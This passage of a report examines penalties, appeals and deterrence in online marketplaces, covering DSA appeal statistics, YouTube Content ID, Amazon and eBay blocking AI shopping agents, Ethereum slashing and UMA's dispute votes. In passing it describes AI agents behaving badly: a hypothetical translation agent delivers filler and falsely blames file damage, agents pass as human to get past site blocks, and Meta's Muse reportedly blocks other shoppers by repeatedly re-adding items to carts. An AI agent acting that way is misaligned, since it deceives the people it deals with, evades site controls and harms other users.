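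A false complaint pays if the accuser's expected gain exceeds the cost of filing plus any expected penalty. Suppose a rival of the translation seller would gain $200 from the seller's suspension and has a 10% chance of bringing it about. The complaint is worth $20 to the rival on average, and an agent can file it for almost nothing. A marketplace could demand a deposit that complainants lose if their complaint fails, but the deposit would have to be more than $22 to deter this rival. An honest buyer whose complaints succeed 90% of the time would then lose about $2.20 per complaint on average. Buyers with small grievances might keep quiet, as many did on eBay.

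Platforms rarely suspend people for false accusations. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms. They imposed 438 suspensions for clearly unfounded reports about other people's content, and 1.65 million for clearly unfounded complaints about the platforms' own decisions. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of the suspensions for unfounded complaints.

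Restricting who can complain may help more. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, YouTube judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for its other copyright tools. The largest of these, Content ID, automatically claims uploads that match recordings supplied by rightsholders, and only 7,626 approved rightsholders have access to it. An open marketplace has to accept complaints from any buyer, so its abuse rate will probably be closer to that of the public form.

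### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally. The table adds more recent figures from the platforms' own reports and YouTube's figures for Content ID.

| Type of appeal | Number | Reversed or resolved for the user |
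|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints in the EU, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| … to TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| … to YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| … to SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| … to Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes decided in the EU, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Content ID disputes worldwide, 2025 | 12.8 million | 67.4% |

The EU figures combine automated and human decisions, and they count removals of single posts or listings together with account suspensions. The Commission runs a public database of moderation decisions, which platforms update almost in real time. It records the reasons a platform gave when it acted, including whether it used automation, but it doesn't show which decisions the platform later reversed. The database and the platforms' reports are not fully consistent. Platforms and regulators discussed the discrepancies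 on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

YouTube's two rates differ by a factor of seven, probably in part because different parties decide the cases. YouTube rules on internal complaints and evidently considers many of them baseless. In a Content ID dispute, the claimant responds first, and the claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes uploaders' wins in late 2023 to claimants who released the claim or failed to respond in time. An uploader can therefore win against a valid claim if the claimant doesn't respond.

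A reversal on a shopping site may not mean that the first decision was wrong. If Amazon removes a toy because its safety certificate is missing, it will restore the listing once the seller sends the certificate, even though the removal was correct on the evidence Amazon had.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Unlike the false-positive rate, the share of appeals that succeed also depends on how many participants cheat and on who appeals. Suppose the 95 defectors and 198 honest agents penalized in the earlier example of 10,000 agents can appeal, and reviewers never make mistakes.

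| Who appeals | Honest appeals | Defectors' appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 198 | 95 | 68% |
| Half of the honest agents, a tenth of the defectors | 99 | 9.5 | 91% |
| One honest agent in twenty, one defector in five | 9.9 | 19 | 34% |
| Everyone, but 1,000 agents defect instead of 100 | 180 | 950 | 16% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the reversal rate ranges from 16% to 91%. A platform could lower its reversal rate by making appeals so slow that honest sellers give up.

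Few people appeal on real platforms. YouTube uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025 and won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. These figures are consistent with a wrongful share of at most about 0.35%, if every undisputed claim was correct, or above 99%, if every undisputed claim was wrong. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. This doesn't show that automation is more accurate than people, because people may be more likely to make a claim by hand when the case is unclear.

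Software agents would appeal differently from human users because an operator can program its agent to contest every penalty, which costs little if appeals are free. Reviewers would then have the same problem as blocklist operators, which is that nearly everyone claims to be innocent.

Measuring the false-positive rate requires test cases where the right answer is known. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They consider the technology advanced and mainly blame YouTube's rules on who can use it. They found that copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, drove the wrongful flags.

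These rates apply to the researchers' test videos and would probably differ for ordinary uploads. In a marketplace with these rates, where p is 55% and q is 45%, a penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain from cheating to deter it. The ratio q/p is 0.82, far above the limit of one third in the translation deal, so any penalty large enough to deter cheats would also drive out honest sellers. A marketplace could run a similar test by planting honest sellers of its own and counting how many its system penalizes.

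### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes content or suspends an account to tell the user why. The explanation must include the facts and the rule the platform relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. For a user in the EU, this should rule out a purely automated rejection like the ones Shokin received.

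Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Users rarely do. Large platforms reported 14,989 such disputes for the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. One reason may be that users don't know about it. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system was working but still developing, and listed five areas with problems, including how platforms inform users and whether they carry out the decisions.

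These articles concern penalties for information that a user has provided, such as a listing or a review. A seller suspended for late deliveries may have to rely instead on Regulation 2019/1150, which covers businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. It requires a platform to give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before closing a seller's account. The platform can skip the notice period if the seller has broken the rules repeatedly or if the law requires faster action. It can also suspend an account immediately if it gives reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. Immediate suspension matters for agents, because an agent that makes 1,000 deals a day could cheat 30,000 customers during the notice period. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

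When an agent uses the account, all these rights belong to the agent's operator. The Digital Services Act protects natural and legal persons who use a platform, and Regulation 2019/1150 protects individuals and companies that sell through one. An agent is none of these, so its operator has to come forward to claim the rights. A platform doesn't have to send its reasons for a ban if it lacks the user's contact details, which an open marketplace may never have collected.

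Many agent markets would fall partly outside these rules. The translation seller in the earlier example sells to a wholesaler, so Regulation 2019/1150 would not protect it. Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt small businesses, and a new agent marketplace may well be one. If the marketplace is only a program on a blockchain, it may be unclear which company has to answer a complaint.

### Blocking agents as a class

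Some shopping sites now block AI agents regardless of how they behave. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse, an AI agent that can shop for its users, then blocked the agent in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had refused the request, and people who try to use Muse on Amazon get an automatic message about unauthorized access, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

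eBay's policy is less sweeping. As Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, explains, its user agreement bans agents that place orders without human review. Muse could still search the site until November 2026, when a user who relied on it for a daily list of watches found that it had lost access. eBay said that it had no blanket ban and blocked unauthorized scraping, but it did not explain why it had blocked Muse. Access was still inconsistent on November 12. Shopify has gone the other way and opened its catalogue of 1 billion listings to agents that buy for their users.

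These blocks do not count as punishments under the deterrence condition, because when a site excludes every agent, p equals q and the block gives no agent a reason to behave better. A block can still prevent harm, as a temporary hold does, and it spares the site the work of judging each agent. It may also protect the site's business. Bishop describes Amazon's decision as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

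eBay's rule on orders is partly a rule about conduct, because an operator can comply by approving each purchase. But it excludes exactly the kind of agent that an open marketplace is for.

Blocks may fall mainly on honest agents. *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* (Ginzburg, 2026) reports a test in which Ginzburg's company sent assistants that identified themselves as agents to the sites of more than 1,500 organizations, and 26% of the sites blocked them. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and its owner's password can often get through, so these defenses "filter for honesty rather than for risk". Ginzburg's company sells AI agents, which gives him a commercial interest in open access, but his argument follows from the deterrence condition. If agents that identify themselves lose access more often than those that pretend to be human, q exceeds p and the block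 rewards deception.

An appeal would not help the excluded agents much either. Plansky could argue that he had not bought the reviews, but an agent excluded for being an agent has no accusation to disprove. Its operator's rights are also uncertain. The operator may keep its account and lose only the use of the agent, which Article 17 probably doesn't cover because the site is not penalizing anything the operator posted.

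A site can instead write rules about what agents do. In October 2026, The Verge found that Muse could stop other shoppers from buying an item on The RealReal, a secondhand fashion site, by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. The RealReal updated its bot defenses in response. Limiting how often any shopper can add the same item back to a cart would address the problem for both people and agents.

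## Ethereum's penalties for validators

Like Amazon, Ethereum punishes automatically, but it confiscates a validator's stake only when the evidence of the offence carries that validator's own signature. Amazon had to guess who was behind the fake reviews of Zac Plansky's rifle scopes.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that validators on many computers keep in agreement. To set up a validator, an operator locks away a stake of at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and runs a program that signs messages with a secret key. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks a validator at random to propose a block of new transactions. Each validator also votes once per epoch (6.4 minutes) on which version of the ledger is correct. Votes count in proportion to their validators' stake. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports that about 881,000 validators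 held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026.

### Two signatures as proof

*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) explains that part of the ledger becomes final once validators with more than two thirds of the stake have backed it in two consecutive epochs. After that, nobody should be able to reverse it. If two conflicting versions both became final, a buyer could pay a seller in one and keep the money in the other. Each version would need votes from more than two thirds of the stake, which adds up to more than four thirds, so validators with at least a third of the stake must have voted for both.

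Voting for both versions is therefore the main offence. The Eth2 Book's *Slashing* chapter, by Benjamin Edgington, gives the exact rules. A validator must not sign two different votes for the same checkpoint (the ledger's state at the start of an epoch). Each vote runs from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, and the span of one of a validator's votes must not enclose the span of another. A validator also must not propose two different blocks for the same 12-second slot.

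Only someone with a validator's secret key can produce its signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Two conflicting signed votes therefore prove the offence, much as two signed contracts prove that someone sold the same house twice. A program can check the votes without hearing from either side, and a rival without the key can't forge them. The votes show that one key signed both messages, but not who was using the key or why.

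Somebody still has to find the two votes and submit them. The validator whose block includes the evidence earns about 0.008 ETH for reporting a 32 ETH validator. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that larger rewards would encourage spam and false reports. The original design also included a payment for whoever found the evidence, but the validator proposing the block can easily copy the finder's report and claim the whole reward. According to Edgington, volunteers have done the searching anyway, and one is enough to watch the entire network. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) found that 81% of slashings up to May 2023 came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence.

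### The initial cut, the correlation penalty and the losses until exit

Ethereum expels a slashed validator and takes part of its stake in three deductions. The 2025 Pectra upgrade reduced the first deduction, which many older guides give as 1/32 of the stake. The values here come from Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which covers that upgrade. Let B be the validator's stake, T the stake of all validators, and S the total stake of validators slashed within 18 days before or after this one.

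- The initial cut is B/4096, or about 0.0078 ETH for a 32 ETH validator. Ethereum takes it at once.
- The correlation penalty is min(B, 3SB/T). Ethereum takes it 18 days later, when it knows how many others committed an offence around the same time.
- The losses until exit build up over about 36 days, during which Ethereum charges the validator as if it were offline. By a formula in Neuder and Monnot (2023), *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, they come to about 0.05 ETH at the current total stake.

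Suppose Ethereum slashes 39 validators with 32 ETH each. Then S is 1,248 ETH, and each validator's correlation penalty is

3 × 1,248 × 32 / 43,800,000 ≈ 0.0027 ETH.

Before Pectra, Ethereum rounded this penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so they would have paid nothing. If it instead slashes validators with one third of all stake, S is 14.6 million ETH and the penalty is

3 × 14,600,000 × 32 / 43,800,000 = 32 ETH,

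which is the whole stake. The table gives the loss for one 32 ETH validator, assuming that the ledger keeps becoming final.

| Stake slashed around the same time | Correlation penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.00007 ETH | 0.058 ETH |
| 39 validators | 0.0027 ETH | 0.061 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| One third of all stake | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

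The operator also misses about 0.08 ETH of income during the 36 days, at the 2.63% annual yield that EconoTimes reports. In total, an isolated offence costs about as much as 39 days offline.

The formula is lenient to isolated offenders because they can do little harm. Offenders with a third of the stake can do much more, so they lose everything. Because S counts ETH and not accounts, the penalty for a given amount of slashed stake is the same however an operator divides it, as Iashin points out in *Max Effective Balance Increase Slashing Risks in Pectra*. Reputation penalties in an agent marketplace lack this property, since an operator with twenty accounts can lose one and keep using the rest.

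But offences can coincide without an attack. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin studied missed votes, which draw a much smaller penalty than double votes. Two validators run by the same operator had brief lapses at the same time 78% more often than randomly matched validators with similar failure rates. Large operators run many validators on the same computer or internet connection, so one fault affects all of those validators.

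A single operator's accident adds little to the correlation penalty, as the case of the 39 validators shows. A fault in widely used software could cost validators much more. In May 2023, bugs in two popular validator programs caused missed votes and briefly stopped the ledger from becoming final. If a bug instead made a program running 20% of the stake sign conflicting votes, each 32 ETH validator running it would lose 19.2 ETH to the correlation penalty, even though no operator had attacked anyone.

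Neuder and Monnot proposed a gentler formula, 9S²B/T². A validator would still lose its whole stake when a third of all validators' stake is involved, but it would lose 0.03 ETH instead of 0.96 at 1%, and 11.5 ETH instead of 19.2 at 20%. The specification kept the original formula, apart from the change in rounding.

### Who has lost stake

Ethereum has rarely slashed validators since they began work in December 2020. TokenPost reports that Ethereum had slashed fewer than 500 by September 2025, when over 1.2 million were active. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* cites a count of 525 by the data firm MigaLabs. Either figure is about 4 for every 10,000 validators active in September 2025.

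Nearly all the slashings seem to have been accidents. Usually, an operator runs the same key on two machines, often so that one can take over if the other fails. If both are running and see slightly different versions of the ledger, they sign conflicting votes. TokenPost likewise links most cases to faulty or badly configured equipment rather than malice. One accident can account for a large share of the total. In November 2023, nearly 100 validators tied to the company Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000.

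Edgington knows of one exception, which was deliberate. Validators often sell the right to fill their blocks to specialist traders. An intermediary hides the block's contents until the validator has signed a summary of it, so that the validator can't steal the traders' ideas. In April 2023, a validator exploited a flaw in the intermediary's software to see the contents early, then signed a different block that took the traders' money. Flashbots' *Post mortem* puts the theft at about $20 million. Flashbots, which maintained the software, has since fixed the flaw.

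Ethereum slashed this validator for signing twice. The initial penalty at the time was 1 ETH, worth about $2,000. Even the whole stake of 32 ETH was worth about $64,000, so no penalty limited to the stake could have deterred a theft of this size.

The signatures also didn't settle whether the validator's owner had committed fraud, though a program could use them to check whether its key had signed twice. US prosecutors later tried two brothers over what appears to be the same exploit, which they valued at about $25 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025), the jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial after three weeks in court and three days of deliberation.

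### The accident of September 10, 2025

One of the largest slashing incidents resulted from routine maintenance. The validators belonged to Ankr, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure, and used SSV, a system that splits a validator's work among several operators to make failures and slashing less likely. The account below is based on SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), with times in UTC.

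At 11:51, SSV's monitoring detected one slashed validator, which turned out to be a separate case. At 13:17 it detected a second wave, and by 13:25 SSV's staff had traced all the affected validators to one group. They contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut the group down at 13:45. By then Ethereum had slashed 39 validators. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV, using the same keys.

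Ankr admitted the mistake, so this explanation doesn't depend only on SSV, which has an obvious interest in blaming someone else. EthStaker (2025), a community group for validator operators, also attributed the slashings to operator error and ruled out a software fault. The cause of the separate case is less clear. SSV's logs contained only one of the validator's two signatures, so the other probably came from outside SSV's system, but SSV hadn't found its source.

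Early press reports probably overstated the cost. CryptoSlate calculated from one validator's reported loss of 0.3 ETH that the group of 39 might have lost over $52,000. Cryptonewz (2025) adds that this validator had a stake of 2,020 ETH, far more than the usual 32. If all 39 had staked 32 ETH, they would have lost 0.3 ETH in total at first, or about $1,300, and about 2.4 ETH, or $10,000, including the later penalties.

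Twenty-eight minutes passed between the alert and the shutdown, enough time for each validator to vote about four times. In other accidents, operators have had more time to react. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Increase the MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE*, the company Staked.us took hours to notice a problem but lost fewer than a hundred of its thousands of validators. An operator who sees the first few validators slashed can switch off the rest. Since the Pectra upgrade, operators can merge up to 64 ordinary validators into one, but they then lose this warning because the first conflicting vote affects the whole merged stake. Iashin finds that merging raises the risk mainly for small operators. An agent marketplace could preserve the warning by suspending a few of an operator's agents first, unless the offence is dangerous enough to justify stopping them all at once.

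### Does slashing deter attacks?

Slashing may deter attackers so well that only accidents remain, or hardly anyone may have had a reason to attack and the penalties fell on careless operators. The share of accidents can't distinguish between these explanations, because successful deterrence also makes most penalties fall on people who meant no harm, as in the example of 10,000 agents. Considering what an offender could have gained helps tell them apart.

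A lone validator gains nothing by voting twice, because its 32 ETH is less than a millionth of the total stake and can't make a second version of the ledger final. The absence of deliberate double votes by small operators is therefore weak evidence that the penalty deters them. A single validator can, however, profit from proposing two blocks. *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) analyzes several ways to steal from traders by doing this. The penalty did not stop one validator that had a chance to take $20 million.

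A coalition with a third of the stake could do far more damage, and none has tried. The threat of losing its entire stake may be the reason. But such an attack would probably also reduce the value of ETH, ruin the companies involved and lead to prosecutions, and these risks may be deterrents too.

Solana, another large blockchain, has run without automatic slashing. Its participants could confiscate an attacker's stake only by agreeing to restart the network, and according to the blockchain company Helius, they have never confiscated stake this way. This suggests that a large blockchain can avoid serious attacks by validators without automatic slashing, although Solana is only one example and differs from Ethereum in many other ways.

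The evidence therefore suggests that slashing has mostly hit careless operators. The risk of slashing still gives operators a good reason to keep a key in one place. Edgington notes that Buterin wanted to penalize double proposals specifically to discourage people from running a main machine and a backup at the same time. Running such a backup isn't worth the risk, because a day offline costs a 32 ETH validator less than 0.004 ETH, including missed income, while an isolated slashing costs about 0.14 ETH.

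The penalty may also fall on someone who had no control over the mistake. Many people hand their ETH to a company that runs validators for them. If the company runs two validators with the same key, its customers lose money unless it compensates them.

### The argument over the initial cut

Edgington argues that Ethereum should drop the initial cut. He thinks its only effect has been to punish small operators for setting up their machines badly, which he considers too harsh. The correlation penalty would still apply to a real attack.

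The main argument for the initial cut is that it deters validators from slashing themselves on purpose. When too many validators are offline for the ledger to become final, Ethereum gradually drains the stakes of the absent ones, a process called the inactivity leak. If slashing were cheap, an offline validator could sign two conflicting votes and report itself to escape the leak. But a slashed validator continues to pay penalties for its absence for 36 days, including any leak, so it does not escape. Edgington adds that a validator that wants to leave can resign. Neuder and Monnot require only that slashing cost more than resigning while offline, and one participant in the discussion of their post wrote that the initial cut "can and should be removed".

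A better argument for a substantial initial cut is that it deters theft by a single validator. A validator that proposes two conflicting blocks is almost certain to be penalized, because anyone can see both once they are published. With p close to 1 and q close to 0, the deterrence condition is roughly g < L. Including missed income, L was about 1.1 ETH under the old cut and is now about 0.14 ETH. If another flaw let validators steal from traders, many more small thefts would now be profitable.

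As a compromise, Ethereum's developers kept the immediate penalty but made it very small. They wanted operators to merge their validators, and under the old rule a merged validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH immediately. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* puts the new penalty for such a validator at 0.5 ETH. This exactly covers the reward for reporting the offence, so Ethereum does not have to create new currency to pay the reward.

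The old cut had risen in stages, from 0.25 ETH at launch to 0.5 and then 1, and the multiplier in the correlation penalty had risen from 1 to 2 and then 3. Developers had wanted lighter penalties while operators were still learning to run the system. A new agent marketplace has the same reason to start with small penalties, since its early accidents will include many that nobody foresaw.

### When the offenders control the punishment

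Supporters of slashing often measure Ethereum's security by the money an attacker would lose. With roughly $100 billion staked, a third of the stake is worth about $33 billion. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows that a large stake does not guarantee this much security. A penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a final block. A coalition large enough to decide what becomes final can therefore exclude its own penalty and withdraw its stake.

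Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that, in their model, profit-seeking validators can find out whether enough others are willing to join an attack before anyone commits a punishable offence. This counters the usual argument that a coalition that large would never form because anyone who started the attack to see who would join would lose a stake first. If too few validators are willing, nobody loses anything, and if enough are, the attack is profitable however small the gain is relative to the stake. In the deterrence condition, p falls to zero, so a larger L does not deter the attack.

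The idealized model assumes a coalition with more power than it needs to finalize two conflicting versions of the blockchain, and it leaves out any fall in ETH's value that an attack might cause. It also doesn't apply to enforcers outside the blockchain, such as a court or users who agree to abandon the attackers' version. Chung and Liu-Zhang also accept that slashing may be useful against carelessness. An agent marketplace would have the same weakness if the sellers it regulates also ran the system that confiscates their stakes, though a court or an independent company could still punish them.

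### Offences that leave no proof

Even on Ethereum, many faults are impossible to prove. A validator should check the transactions in a block before voting for it, but checking takes computing power. *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum* (Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ethereum can't detect whether a validator has done this. It can't punish a lazy validator for copying the majority, because the signed vote is the same as a careful validator's.

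Ethereum can detect a missed vote but not its cause, which may be that the validator was switched off or that the network failed to deliver the vote. It normally fines validators very little for absence, which limits the harm to those not at fault. The inactivity leak is harsher, and Pavloff and colleagues show that dishonest validators could in theory exploit it by making honest validators appear absent. This would drain the honest validators' stakes and increase the dishonest validators' share of the votes. Pavloff and colleagues consider the attack unlikely in practice because it would take so long.

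Some offences in an agent marketplace could be as easy to prove as a double vote. If a seller's agent signs contracts giving two buyers exclusive rights to the same translation, the two signatures prove the offence. Signatures could also help with the damaged file. The wholesaler's agent could sign a digital fingerprint of the input file when it sends the job, and the translator's agent could be required to confirm that its copy matches before starting work. The translator's agent could then no longer blame the filler on damage in transit.

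But most disputes in such a market will be about whether the work was good enough. If the translator's agent signs all 5,000 product descriptions, the signature proves that it delivered them, but somebody has to read them to find out whether they are translations or filler. This is why some marketplaces leave the penalty to a vote.

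## Penalties decided by vote

UMA is one of the largest blockchain systems that impose penalties by vote. Its token holders vote to settle disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events, and UMA fines those in the minority. Developers have proposed similar votes to decide whether an AI agent loses its stake.

### From claim to penalty

UMA is an optimistic oracle. An oracle gives a blockchain program information about events in the outside world, and an optimistic one accepts a claim unless somebody objects. A dispute has four steps.

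1. Someone claims that an event has or hasn't happened and puts down a bond, which was $750 on Polymarket in March 2025.
2. Anyone can challenge the claim by putting down a bond of their own. The challenge window lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody objects, the claim stands.
3. After a challenge, UMA's token holders vote, usually within 48 to 96 hours. A vote counts in proportion to the tokens its owner has staked. Voters first submit their choices in scrambled form and reveal them once submissions close, so they can't copy each other.
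4. The losing party forfeits its bond. As UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains, each holder who voted for the losing side or didn't vote also loses 0.1% of their stake, which goes to those who voted for the winning side.

Only about 1.5% of claims are challenged, so the procedure rarely requires a vote. In *ERC-8004*, a forum discussion about an agent registry, one developer describes a 24-hour challenge window for computing jobs. Another describes a panel on which two of three reviewers can give an agent's stake to a dissatisfied client. A 96-hour vote, like a long notice period, may let a cheating agent keep trading for too long.

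A bond discourages careless claims, but its size should be in proportion to the deal. If the wholesaler in the translation deal had to risk a $750 bond to recover $60, it would profit on average only if its chance of winning were at least 93%. If the winner also took the loser's bond, a 48% chance would be enough.

UMA's documentation describes how an attacker could exploit even the fine for not voting, by submitting needless questions to get other holders fined. If enough people voted on 100 of them in one round, a holder who missed them all would lose 10% of their stake. Voters can defend themselves by ignoring such questions, because UMA lets them delete a question after four rounds without a valid result.

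### Why voters predict each other

UMA has no independent record of the truth, so it treats the majority's answer as correct. A voter who wants to avoid the fine should therefore vote the way they expect most others to vote.

Suppose jurors are deciding the translation dispute. Each earns $1 for voting with the majority and loses $1 otherwise. The first few hundred entries are good, so a juror who skims the file will think the seller did the job. One juror reads further and finds the filler, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the others only skimmed. On average, she would lose 40 cents by voting against the seller and gain 40 cents by voting for it. If she had expected this, she wouldn't have read the whole file.

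*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, compares such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by picking the face that most others pick. Voters still tend to choose the true answer when it is obvious. If they can't coordinate, they need an answer they expect everyone else to choose, known as a Schelling point, and the true answer is often the natural candidate. This works less well when checking is expensive or when voters think a large holder will back the wrong answer. Hiding the votes helps, but voters can still say how they will vote, and UMA's voters discuss disputes on the chat service Discord.

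Voters may also have bet on the outcome. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that holders have a strong incentive to be honest, because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. This argument is weaker for small holders than for large ones, because someone who owns 1% of the tokens bears only 1% of any fall in the tokens' total value but keeps all the profit from a bet.

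### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree before April to a deal giving the United States access to Ukrainian minerals. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that between March 24 and 25 the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%. The market then paid out on "yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal.

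Many users blamed a large token holder. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies the account BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, one of the five largest stakes, and voted "yes". Under UMA's 2023 rules, a simple majority decided the result if voters cast at least 5 million tokens in total. If that minimum still applied, the account cast at most 26% of the votes and could not have won alone. The other "yes" votes came from other holders or from the same person's other accounts.

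The motive is unclear, because nobody seems to have made a large profit. UMA's supporters denied any attack and argued that the oracle had worked as intended. Voters may have copied a mistake made by a large holder or by each other. Either way, holders who had correctly voted "no" had to pay fines under the rules, and the money went to those who had voted "yes".

Market prices may have made matters worse. In its guide, UMA tells voters not to rely on the odds, but suggests extra research before voting against strong ones. Since there was no deal, the odds of 100% presumably reflected how bettors expected UMA's voters to vote, so a voter who used them as a check would have been checking against a forecast of the vote.

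Polymarket called the event unprecedented and conceded that the market had paid out too early. But according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025), it stood by the vote and refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure".

On May 8, 2025, UMA raised the agreement needed for a verdict from a simple majority to 65%. If no answer reaches 65%, there is a new round of voting. UMA also began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications of its questions and warning them to check claims for themselves. Later, Polymarket's default rules limited outcome proposals to accounts with at least five proposals in the past six months and accuracy above 95%.

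The higher threshold makes a false verdict harder to pass but lets a smaller group block a true one. *SoK* reports that the five largest wallets control 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%. If everyone votes, the five can together block any verdict, and the 13 can together impose one. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) confirms that UMA's holders still decide Polymarket's disputes.

### Questions without an obvious answer

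The minerals question had a clear answer, and the voters got it wrong. A complaint that a report was poor depends more on judgment, as did a later Polymarket dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed about whether that was a suit. They had traded more than $200 million on the question. UMA's voters decided on "no", and many bettors accused them of bias. When reasonable people disagree about the answer, fining the minority punishes some voters for an honest opinion.

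Language models could make such votes cheaper. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputes that UMA had settled, telling them to search only for information available before the decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's verdict 89.6% of the time. This measures how well a model predicts the voters' decision, which can be wrong, as it was on the minerals deal.

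Using models as jurors could also make agreement meaningless. If most jurors run the same model, they will make the same mistakes and reward each other for them. A juror who runs a better model would then be fined for disagreeing.

Clearer rules may not prevent many disputes, either. Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from conflicting or changing evidence.

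### Appeals and forks

*SoK* recommends secret ballots, randomly chosen panels, and appeals to larger panels with higher bonds. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, offers appeals. With appeals, a small panel can settle most cases cheaply, and anyone trying to bribe the jurors has to bribe more of them each time the other side appeals.

The table shows how often a majority of jurors would get the answer wrong in three cases. In the first, all jurors are honest but each has a 30% chance of error. In the second, an attacker controls a quarter of the juror pool, and the other jurors never make mistakes. The third combines the attacker with a 30% chance of error for each honest juror.

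| Jurors | Honest errors only | Attacker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 16% | 46% |
| 7 | 13% | 7% | 45% |
| 15 | 5% | 2% | 42% |

Larger panels make wrong verdicts much rarer when only one of these problems is present, but barely help when both are, because each vote is then nearly as likely to be wrong as right. An appeal also helps only those who can afford the bond. A seller with a $60 dispute may accept a wrong verdict rather than risk a bond of several hundred dollars.

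If the voters themselves are corrupt, the remaining option is a fork, in which the community splits the token into two versions and confiscates the offenders' tokens in one of them. Users then choose which version to accept, and the abandoned one loses its value. The blockchain company EigenLayer has proposed this for faults that observers can agree on but cannot prove. The minerals verdict might have qualified, since anyone could check that there was no signed deal. A disagreement over a translation would not qualify, and $60 is too small a sum to justify splitting a currency.

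### How TRUST fines dissenters

In *TRUST*, human auditors vote on whether a piece of an AI system's reasoning is sound. One who votes against the consensus loses money with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

where r is the auditor's reputation, between 0 and 1. Suppose the limits p_min and p_max are 0.05 and 0.5. The same honest error then leads to a fine with probability 0.095 at a reputation of 0.9 and 0.365 at a reputation of 0.3.

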